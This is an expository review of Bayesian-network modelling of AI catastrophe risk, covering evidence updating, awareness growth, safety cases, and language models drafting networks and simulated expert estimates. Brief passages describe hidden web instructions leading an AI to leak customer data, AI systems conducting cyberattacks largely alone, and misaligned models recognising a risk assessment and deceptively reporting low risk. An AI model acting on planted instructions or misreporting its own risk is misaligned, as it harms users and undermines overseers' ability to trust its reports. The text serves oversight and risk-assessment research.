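Another test showed a kind of error that could also occur in models of AI risk. The software received data on which patients smoked and which were short of breath, but not on which had bronchitis. It overestimated how many smokers had bronchitis and underestimated how often bronchitis made people breathless. These errors offset each other, so it still estimated the link between smoking and breathlessness correctly. Records of AI incidents have a similar gap. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that it is often hard to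 tell how far AI, rather than people, was responsible. A model updated with such records could estimate total losses correctly but get AI's share of them wrong.

### New evidence in a network for cyber risk

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed using these methods to tell when AI-enabled cyberattacks have become an intolerable risk. Many AI companies have published thresholds that would require stronger safeguards, but most describe what a system can do, using terms such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. Jackson and colleagues would break a threshold into measurable variables. In their phishing example, one variable is how much AI increases the number of attacks. It has four possible levels and may depend on which AI tools criminals can get and how well companies detect phishing. A final node could give a probability for each risk level, from low to intolerable.

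Maintainers can add new evidence to this network in two ways. If a new AI system is found to have a certain ability, they set the corresponding variable, and the software recalculates the probability that the risk is intolerable. If they obtain data on actual attacks, they revise the tables. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each expert's estimate as if it came from a sample, with a larger sample for a more confident expert, and then updating the estimate with the data. When cases have missing values, they suggest the expectation maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating those values from the current tables and re-estimating the tables from the completed cases.

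Jackson and colleagues present the network as an illustration of the method rather than a finished tool, and warn about its inputs. Tests of AI systems usually cover narrow skills and show only the minimum a system can do. Security companies' reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing, because fear of these threats increases demand. Jackson and colleagues would therefore combine several kinds of sources.

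Jackson and colleagues would also test the network against real cyberattack campaigns, and two from 2025 would be hard tests. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month, personally directing much of the work. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work alone. A network built after the first case might have had a variable for how much AI helps a human attacker, but none for how much of the attack AI conducts alone. Jackson and colleagues therefore say that maintainers must regularly review the network's structure as well as its parameters.

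### Possibilities that the model lacks

Conditioning on evidence only moves probability among the possibilities already in a model, so it cannot raise the probability of one the model leaves out. The 2025 cybercrime models, for example, could not represent an attack with no human attacker.

Philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility "awareness growth". In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it, reverse Bayesianism, under which the probabilities of the old possibilities shrink to make room for the new one but keep the same ratios to each other. Suppose a modeller attributes 60% of serious AI incidents to criminals, 30% to accidents and 10% to misaligned systems, and then realises that a friendly government's AI operations could also cause incidents. If the new cause gets 20%, the others fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. The rule doesn't specify how much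 probability the new cause should get.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that the rule does not hold in general. They defend a more restricted version, according to the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University. An example shows how keeping the proportions can go wrong. Suppose a company's AI system sends customer data to a stranger without instruction from its users. The modeller thinks 20% of such systems are misaligned, and that a misaligned system has a 32% chance of doing this, compared with 2% for one that works as intended. The leak raises the probability of misalignment from 20% to 80%.

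Then the modeller learns that attackers can hide instructions in web pages, and that even a system working as intended may follow them. Applying reverse Bayesianism to the modeller's current beliefs would keep the odds of misalignment at 4 to 1. But the leak is now much weaker evidence of misalignment. If hidden instructions cause a leak in 10% of aligned and misaligned systems alike, independently of any other cause, the probability of misalignment should fall from 80% to about 45%.

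The modeller could reach the 45% by going back to the beliefs held before the leak, adding the new possibility, and then updating on the leak again. This works only if the maintainers recorded the evidence separately from the probabilities it produced, rather than just typing 80% into the table.

Other critics think the rule needs more than a small repair. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of its general version gives the right results. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an old possibility. A modeller who assumes all attackers are human will give "a person did it" and "an outside attacker did it" the same probability. Once AI systems can attack by themselves, the two probabilities should differ, so the rule can't preserve all the old proportions. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, therefore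 separates two stages. For a modeller, the first is revising the list of possibilities and the second is assigning probabilities.

A discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original theory to cover this case. Schipper (2025) shows that someone who is slightly unsure of their starting probabilities may switch to a different set of probabilities after becoming aware of a new possibility. Maintainers may reasonably do the same, because finding an overlooked route to disaster is a reason to doubt the people who drew up the original list of routes.

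A modeller can sometimes add a new cause as another parent of an existing node. Suppose the company's model has no node for thieves copying the system. Adding one as a parent expands the table for a serious incident from four rows to eight. The four old rows now apply only if there is no theft, and experts fill in the four new ones. If theft has a 5% chance and would lead to an incident 40% of the time, the overall probability rises from 11.4% to 12.8%. This works only if the experts who supplied the old rows weren't already allowing for theft without saying so.

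Modellers can also reserve some probability for a node called "other pathways", and past surprises can help them choose how much. Suppose an expert estimates that 5% of incidents will fit none of the listed pathways, and this estimate counts as much as 20 observed incidents. If 3 of the next 20 incidents fit none, the estimate rises to 10%. When maintainers identify one of these other pathways, they can give it its own node and take its probability from the reserve. But the reserve has no causes attached to it, so a government can't use the model to find out which policy would reduce it.

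Some discoveries require rebuilding the model. If AI systems begin to choose their own targets, for example, the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the probability of success all need new definitions. Revising one table at a time would leave the others based on the old definitions.

### Assumption registers and update triggers

Participants in the 2026 workshop recommended a register that lists the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence and level of confidence for each. When new evidence arrives, maintainers can then see which assumptions it calls into question. The table below shows what part of a register might look like for the company's model. The last column goes beyond the workshop's recommendation and makes the register easier to act on.

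| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reason to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of companies monitor weakly | An audit of 20 companies | Medium | Large cuts in monitoring staff |
| Misalignment and weak monitoring are independent | None | Low | Both found repeatedly at the same companies |
| Thieves can't copy the system | The developer's own security review | Low | Any confirmed theft |

The second row concerns a missing arrow, which a register limited to parameters would overlook.

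Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but most thought that important changes in the evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule was not enough. Jackson and colleagues give four examples of triggers: the release of a much more capable AI system, a report of a new kind of attack, new evaluation results, and the failure of a core assumption. A model revised every January could be badly wrong by June, and in a year with little new evidence the revision might change nothing.

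Triggers work only if someone notices the event and admits that it counts. They are also more likely to catch dramatic news than slow changes or events that fail to happen. For example, Murray and colleagues say modellers should review a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage if recorded losses hardly change, but no single day's news would prompt that review. A sensible compromise is to write down the triggers in advance and also set a deadline for checking every entry.

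A sensitivity analysis can show which entries to watch most closely. If doubling a parameter hardly changes the final result, the maintainers can tolerate an old estimate of it. Workshop participants also discussed checking whether the ranking of the most influential variables stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking makes errors in the inputs less worrying, but it doesn't show that the model describes the world correctly.

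### Testing one part at a time

Researchers can test some parts of a model of AI catastrophe, even though they have no record of catastrophes to test it against. In an uplift study, for example, they randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI system and compare how well the two groups perform. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the model's estimates with the study's results before adding those results to the model. Afterwards, the estimates will partly match the results by construction.

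Suppose a model includes a 50% chance that a novice with AI completes a certain step of an attack, and 13 of 40 such novices complete it in a trial. If the original estimate has the weight of 20 cases, the updated estimate is 38%. This change reduces the calculated risk of the whole attack by about a quarter if every step has to succeed. But the trial doesn't measure how many people will attempt such attacks or how much damage they will do. Unlike real attackers, the volunteers face no risk of arrest, and the researchers have told them which step to attempt.

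### Who should maintain the model

AI companies know the most about their own systems and can see how people use them, which makes them obvious candidates to build and update risk models. They also have a commercial reason to make the risks look small. Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce at least the basic models, with outside evaluators free to check, challenge and extend them using independent information. Another proposed safeguard would bar organisations from auditing the risk model of a developer they sell services to.

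Participants considered combining the work of many teams through a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses independent climate models and reports on them together. They also noted that the panel works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates, and that a similar body for AI would face pressure from companies as well as governments.

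People who maintain a model need information that others may not want to share. Participants cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because airlines hesitated to report problems directly to their regulator. They also suggested legal protection for people who disclose a danger in good faith before anyone has fixed it. A detailed model of an attack might help attackers, so some participants would publish general findings widely and give sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its exact parameters, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. But outsiders can't tell when the parameters are out of date if they can't see them.

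### Dynamic safety cases

Developers can also connect a judgment about risk to new evidence by using a dynamic safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An ordinary safety case supports a decision at one time, such as whether to release the system. In a dynamic safety case, the developer links the claims to indicators that it keeps monitoring, and reopens a claim when its indicator passes a set limit.

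*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument depends on the claims that the system would not help criminals carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. In a dynamic version of the argument, the developer might link the first claim to the system's results on a cyber range. If someone built better tools around the system and it then completed a simulated attack, the developer would have to restrict the system or find a different argument.

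Barrett and colleagues show that high confidence in such an argument requires even higher confidence in each of its parts. They studied a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. If monitoring lowered confidence in one part to 80%, confidence in the whole fragment would fall to about 77%. This calculation assumes that the parts are independent. They think that several different arguments for the same claim might ease the problem.

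A safety case requires the developer to support every claim, so a claim without evidence is a reason not to release the system. In a risk model built as a Bayesian network, however, a variable without evidence keeps its starting probability, and a low guess can keep the calculated risk low for years. Safety cases are therefore better suited to deciding whether a particular system may stay in use, while risk models are better suited to comparing policies or estimating how much harm to expect.

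The two methods can work together. A developer might claim that its system adds less than $1 billion a year to expected losses from cybercrime, and cite a risk model as evidence. The model's maintainers would then have to tell the developer whenever an update raised the estimate above that limit, and the developer would have to reopen the claim. But neither method gives a warning about a danger that nobody has included. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outside critics whose explicit job is to find flaws in the developer's argument, and the model's maintainers could ask the same critics to look for missing pathways.

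## Using language models to build and refresh models

When outside critics point out a missing pathway, someone still has to turn the objection into nodes and estimate probabilities for the new tables. Experts may need weeks or months to estimate the probabilities for a single cybercrime model. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to turn arguments into graphs and to estimate probabilities in place of experts.

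### From a text to a network

Valentin Meyer, who criticised MTAIR for the labour its models required, built AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), a prototype that turns a written argument into a Bayesian network. The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* (2025) shows how the system processes a three-sentence passage in which rain makes the grass wet, the sprinkler also makes it wet, and people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains.

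1. A language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, picks out the variables and the causal links between them.
2. It writes them as an indented outline, with each cause below its effect. "Wet grass" is at the top, "rain" and "sprinkler" are below it, and "rain" appears again below "sprinkler".
3. Ordinary software turns the outline into questions that cover every row of every table. One asks how likely wet grass is if it rains and the sprinkler is off.
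4. A language model answers the questions. If the text states a probability, the answer should repeat it. Otherwise the language model infers one from words such as "likely", or supplies a plausible default.
5. The software checks that the graph has no loops, fills in the tables and draws a diagram that users can explore.

The finished network contains these probabilities:

| Variable | Condition | Probability |
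|---|---|---|
| Rain | none | 20% |
| Sprinkler on | rain | 1% |
| Sprinkler on | no rain | 40% |
| Wet grass | rain, sprinkler on | 99% |
| Wet grass | rain, sprinkler off | 80% |
| Wet grass | no rain, sprinkler on | 90% |
| Wet grass | no rain, sprinkler off | 1% |

A user can now reason backwards. Seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 20% to 35%.

The passage hardly supports such exact figures. "Usually don't" became 1%, although most people would use a stronger phrase for something that happens one time in a hundred. Nothing in the passage indicates how often it rains. The first six of the seven figures match a widely used teaching example, so they may come from there.

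The network needs only these seven numbers, but the software requests 18 probabilities, including the probability of each opposite outcome and the overall probabilities of the sprinkler being on and the grass being wet. These extra answers can contradict the seven. Here, the seven numbers imply that the sprinkler is on 32% of the time and the grass is wet 45% of the time, but the published output has these two figures roughly reversed.

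In another of the chapter's examples, the outline omits a condition. According to the input, power-seeking AI threatens humanity unless someone has solved alignment. The outline has nodes for artificial general intelligence, an intelligence explosion, power-seeking and existential risk, but none for alignment. Anyone who saw only the network would think power-seeking was equally dangerous whether or not alignment had been solved.

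### Carlsmith's argument as a network of 23 variables

Meyer also ran the system on Carlsmith's report. The resulting network has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and the software generated more than 100 questions about its probabilities. Carlsmith's main argument supplies only six numbers, so the language model had to infer most of the answers.

The prompt for the outline tells the language model to represent the author's own view and not to improve it, but the prompt for the probabilities addresses the language model as an expert in probabilistic reasoning and asks it to estimate them. The published template for the probability prompt has places for the outline and the questions, but none for the original text. Unless that text is still in the conversation, the language model can't look up what Carlsmith wrote. A network attributed to Carlsmith may therefore contain mostly the language model's opinions.

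In a published excerpt, existential catastrophe has an overall probability of 5%, which is Carlsmith's total. But human disempowerment has a probability of 20.8%, and catastrophe follows 95% of the time if disempowerment happens and never otherwise, which implies a 19.8% chance of catastrophe. The 20.8% matches the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises. Disempowerment comes well after those, and his figure for it is 5.4%. The published code labels each node in the diagram with the separately stated total, so users would see 5% on the diagram while the tables implied nearly four times as much. Recalculating every total from the tables would catch both this error and the sprinkler error.

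### Two readers and one paper

Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, both experienced in formal logic, tested whether people agree on how to turn an argument into a network. They independently converted Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's 2022 article about how current and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Each did the work by hand, which took four to six hours.

They agreed closely on the structure. In their outline, for example, compromised political decision-making raises the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and climate catastrophe. They differed by up to 30 percentage points on probabilities, because the article rarely gives numbers. For its claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", Meyer thinks reasonable readers could choose anything from 40% to 70%. Such differences compound over a chain of steps. If an author used similar wording for five steps, one reader could calculate an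 overall probability of 1% and another 17%.

The readers also found some decisions about structure hard. They had to decide whether AI surveillance helps cause a stable repressive regime or is part of what makes a regime repressive, because only a cause should have its own arrow and probability. They also struggled with passages about AI development and international politics affecting each other, which would form a loop in the network.

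*AMTAIR* reports that the system processed the same article in under two minutes, while an appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*, says only that it would. Neither shows the network the system produced, so the agreement between the two readers is not evidence that the system can match them. The appendix also doesn't show where the readers differed, because it prints what appears to be one outline twice, with small spelling differences. For Carlsmith's report, Meyer writes that the system found the same main chain as human readers and that its probabilities fell within their range, but gives no figures.

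The podcast study *Why They Disagree* is a better test of whether language models can extract arguments, because two doctoral students checked the output. They accepted nearly all of it, but they were judging premises and conclusions, which are easier to verify than causal arrows and probabilities.

Meyer planned a fuller validation with five to ten experts, comparisons between different authors' worldviews, and live feeds from forecasting sites such as Metaculus, but the thesis includes none of these. Meyer also recommends testing the system on contradictory, circular and deliberately misleading arguments, calls the validation in the thesis "preliminary", and accepts that the models will quickly go out of date unless someone maintains them.

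### Simulated experts for the cybercrime models

If a text contains no usable probability, the modeller needs someone to estimate it. Murray and colleagues used language models in place of experts for eight of their nine cybercrime scenarios. They wrote descriptions of five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and gave each to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each question, Claude broke the benchmark task into steps and rated their difficulty. It then made a first estimate, considered the range of plausible values and gave a final answer. The team used only one round of answers because a second had made little difference in early trials.

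The simulated panel's probabilities for the ransomware scenario were on average within 6% of the nine human experts' probabilities and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'.

Such gaps compound because the model multiplies these quantities. If a simulated panel's estimates are 70% below the human ones for both the number of attackers and the number of attacks each makes, its estimate of total losses will be 91% lower even if all its other estimates match. The human panel could be wrong instead, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated experts may systematically underestimate total risk.

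The simulated experts also sometimes expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only easier tasks, even though the prompt stated that the first AI could do the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have been reacting to how relevant each task was to the attack, or may have judged the tasks' difficulty more accurately than they had when ranking them. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give estimates that rose steadily with difficulty.

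Unlike the simulated panel, the human panel also became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Greater uncertainty is sensible for abilities nobody has yet observed.

### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) automates the whole Delphi process. Five language-model personas replace the panellists, and another language model acts as the facilitator. Fritz also worked on the cybercrime models.

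Nobody can observe the true value of most quantities in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on a related task with known answers. They removed one AI system's score from a table of results for Cybench, BountyBench or CyberGym and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. This test did not compare the panel's estimates with those of human experts.

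Hiding the names of the benchmark and the AI systems reduced the correlation from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Someone who always guesses the average of the other scores will get a negative correlation, because removing a high score lowers the average of the rest. The panel therefore uses the information it receives, but most of the improvement came from the AI systems' names. Knowing that a newer Claude model usually beats an older one helps a great deal to predict a benchmark score, but it doesn't help to predict how many criminals will take up ransomware.

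The panel was also too confident. The ranges it gave contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz next repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, two human panels had estimated how likely someone is to develop working malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by an average of 5 percentage points. But the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's panel must have differed from the second by at least 11.6. Agreement with one panel is weak evidence of accuracy if another panel gives quite different answers.

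In the second study, which used Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, the simulated panels again came close to the human experts on probabilities and did worse on quantities. This time, Claude Opus 4.1 estimated a larger increase in attacks than the human experts did for the more capable AI systems, while GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to theirs. In Murray and colleagues' own comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had erred in the other direction. A modeller therefore can't correct for the bias by multiplying every simulated estimate by the same factor.

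One large gap between the simulated and human estimates came from a misunderstood question. The experts had to estimate how much a victim pays, given that the victim pays at all. The briefing put this at $550,000 without AI, and also stated that 30% of victims pay. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the personas' written reasons. Once they had clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. A modeller without a human panel for comparison could still have noticed that the estimates were below the figure for a world without AI, but might have missed a smaller misreading.

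The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the human median was 120 millimetres and both simulated panels gave about 65. For 2300, the two language models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

### Five personas and one language model

Human panels are useful partly because their members have read different things and made different mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much variety the personas provide in the ransomware scenario. The figures are average differences in percentage points.

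| | First round | After the facilitator's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same language model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different language models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Changing the language model mattered twice as much as changing the persona, and almost nine times as much after the summary. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware study with five nearly identical "superforecasters", the panel's estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points. Murray and colleagues found less variety among their simulated experts than among the human ones, and suspect that their personas were too similar.

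Adding personas does little to reduce an error they all share. Suppose each persona's estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points because of the language model and by 2 points because of the persona. A single estimate will typically be wrong by about 10.2 points. Averaging five personas reduces this to 10.04, and averaging 25 reduces it to 10.01. If five language models each had an error of 10.2 points and their errors were independent, averaging them would reduce it to 4.6. Developers train language models on much of the same text, so their errors aren't fully independent and the real improvement would be smaller.

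The small spread after the final round can make a simulated panel appear to have reached a well-founded consensus. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the differences between language models as better signs of uncertainty.

These personas have different jobs, such as reverse-engineering malware or checking compliance, but a modeller interested in AI takeover would need personas with different worldviews. A language model could probably imitate Soares or Thorstad well, since their arguments are public. That might help the modeller find a missing node, but ten imitations of Soares would supply no more evidence than his own review.

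### Prior distributions

Language models can also suggest which values of a parameter are plausible before the modeller has seen any data. These suggestions form a prior distribution, which the modeller updates as data come in. According to Jackson and colleagues, AutoElicit, a system by Capstick and others, uses language models to generate prior distributions for linear predictive models, in which each parameter describes how strongly one variable affects the prediction. Human experts can add what they know in ordinary language, without choosing a distribution themselves.

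This could be useful for AI risk, where data are scarce. But Capstick and colleagues designed and tested AutoElicit for tasks such as classifying patients, where variables are clearly defined and data eventually arrive. Jackson and colleagues warn that the nodes of an AI risk model may be much more ambiguous. They also cite Selby and others, who found that language models can produce informative priors but do worse on subjects that are rare in their training data. Different language models also gave inconsistent answers.

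Overconfidence is a particular problem in a prior because a narrow range gives the estimate more weight relative to new data. Suppose a language model estimates that attackers succeed at a step 30% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the estimate carries as much weight as 83 observed cases, compared with only 20 if the standard deviation is 10 points. A modeller should widen such priors before using them, because the simulated panels' ranges often missed the true benchmark scores.

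### Forecasts with known answers

AI systems have become much better at forecasting events that happen within months. Metaculus regularly compares bots (programs that forecast without human help) with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

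| Period | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is too small to show that either team was better. Individually, professionals still took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding simulated forecasters can make a panel worse if many of them are weak.

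Other results point the same way. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found the best AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

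The simulated panels used language models from 2025, so a panel built today might do better. But forecasters on these sites get frequent feedback and answer questions whose outcomes become known. The success rate of a hypothetical attacker with a hypothetical AI system has no such outcome. As Lorenz and Fritz point out, a single successful attack is compatible with many different success rates. A good forecasting record is therefore better evidence for a bot's estimate of next year's reported cyberattacks than for its estimate of the probability that humanity permanently loses control.

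Bots could still help with live forecasts by answering the conditional questions that a probability table needs, which people on forecasting sites seldom answer. A bot can answer all 16 questions for a node with four parents in minutes. Only one of the 16 combinations of parent states will occur, so at most one of those answers can be checked against an outcome.

### Running the estimates again

Human panels are slow to reconvene, and their members remember their previous answers. Researchers can rerun a simulated panel with new evidence and no memory of the old estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz added post-2018 ice-sheet observations to the briefing for the sea-level study, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11–28%. The added source dates from 2023, before GPT-5.1's training cutoff, so it may already have been in the training data. The result shows that the estimates respond to the briefing,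 but not that they change by the right amount.

A maintainer also has to distinguish a real change in an estimate from random variation in the language model's output. Meyer notes that a language model may extract slightly different structures or probabilities from the same text each time, even at its least random setting. Suppose ten runs with last year's evidence give estimates between 28% and 34%. If ten runs with this year's evidence give 41–47%, the new evidence has probably changed the estimate. If they give 30–36%, the maintainer has little reason to change the table. The comparison works only if the language model and the prompt stay the same. When maintainers switch to a newer language model, they should run it on the old evidence first.

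The same applies to structure. If a second extraction adds a node for alignment, the argument in the text may have changed, or the first extraction may have missed that node. Running AMTAIR several times on each version of a text would help distinguish these cases, and a link that appears in only half the runs is worth a closer look from a human reader.

### AI systems that estimate the risk of AI systems

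Jackson and colleagues warn that simulated experts make risk assessment circular, because the systems producing the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. One danger is that language models trained on little text about some kind of attack may all leave it out of a risk model and fail to notice the omission. Another is that more capable systems may recognise that they are part of a risk assessment and adjust their answers.

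Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new system is misaligned, and asks the system how risky its release would be. Suppose also that an aligned system would report a low risk 90% of the time. How much a low estimate should reassure the company depends on how often a misaligned system would also report a low risk.

| Chance that a misaligned system reports a low risk | Probability of misalignment after a low estimate |
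|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 100% | 22% |

A language model's low estimate of AI risk is reassuring only if a misaligned system would be less likely than an aligned one to give it. If a misaligned system would be more likely to give it, the estimate is a slight reason for concern.

Testing the system on questions with known answers can reveal ignorance and poor calibration, but it protects less against deception, because a system could answer those questions honestly and lie only where nobody can check. Even for an honest system, success on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The panels that predicted benchmark scores to within about 5 points still disagreed with human experts, and with each other, about the number of attacks.

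Using language models from several developers helps more with errors peculiar to one model than with errors they share. It also prevents any system from being the only judge of its own safety. But the models may agree only because their training text overlaps, and that text increasingly includes risk estimates. Lorenz and Fritz chose cybersecurity studies published after the language models' training data ended, so that the models couldn't have memorised the experts' answers. Newer models may have been trained on those studies, so researchers will need new or unpublished results from human panels to repeat the test.

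Meyer's main safeguard is human review between the stages, including a check of the outline before a language model adds probabilities, when a missing node for alignment is still easy to fix. Meyer also argues in *Discussion* that the realistic alternative is often no formal model, since few people take the time to build one by hand. A reviewer who starts from a finished outline may still overlook what it leaves out, so it would be safer to list the main variables before seeing the draft. Numbers are harder to review. One expert looked through all of Murray and colleagues' simulated estimates for implausible values. Such a check can catch an absurd figure, but it may miss an error that makes every estimate of a quantity somewhat too low, because each may look plausible by itself.

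Even an accurate simulated panel may lack legitimacy. Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of its estimates than of those from human experts, whose judgment carries institutional authority. *Discussion* considers the related objection that turning policy debates into graphs and equations gives more influence to people who are comfortable with them. Meyer replies that a diagram with plain-language descriptions lets more people inspect an expert's reasoning. That is true only if the diagram matches the calculation behind it, and the diagram in the published version of Carlsmith's argument does not.

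Written reasons are another partial answer, because anyone can read them and object. Reading them exposed the misunderstanding about ransom payments. But when Lorenz and Fritz sorted the human and simulated experts' reasons into 11 patterns, the patterns explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the task explained. A reader who accepts every argument in a rationale may still have little idea why the estimate is 40% rather than 60%.

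Jackson and colleagues favour combining automated estimates with human oversight. The comparisons so far suggest that language models can draft probabilities close to a known baseline, while people concentrate on open-ended quantities, distant dates and any quantity for which the models' estimates differ. If the human ransomware panel had needed to estimate only four of its ten quantities, its members would have given 1,440 answers instead of 3,600 and could have spent more time on the numbers that most affected the result.
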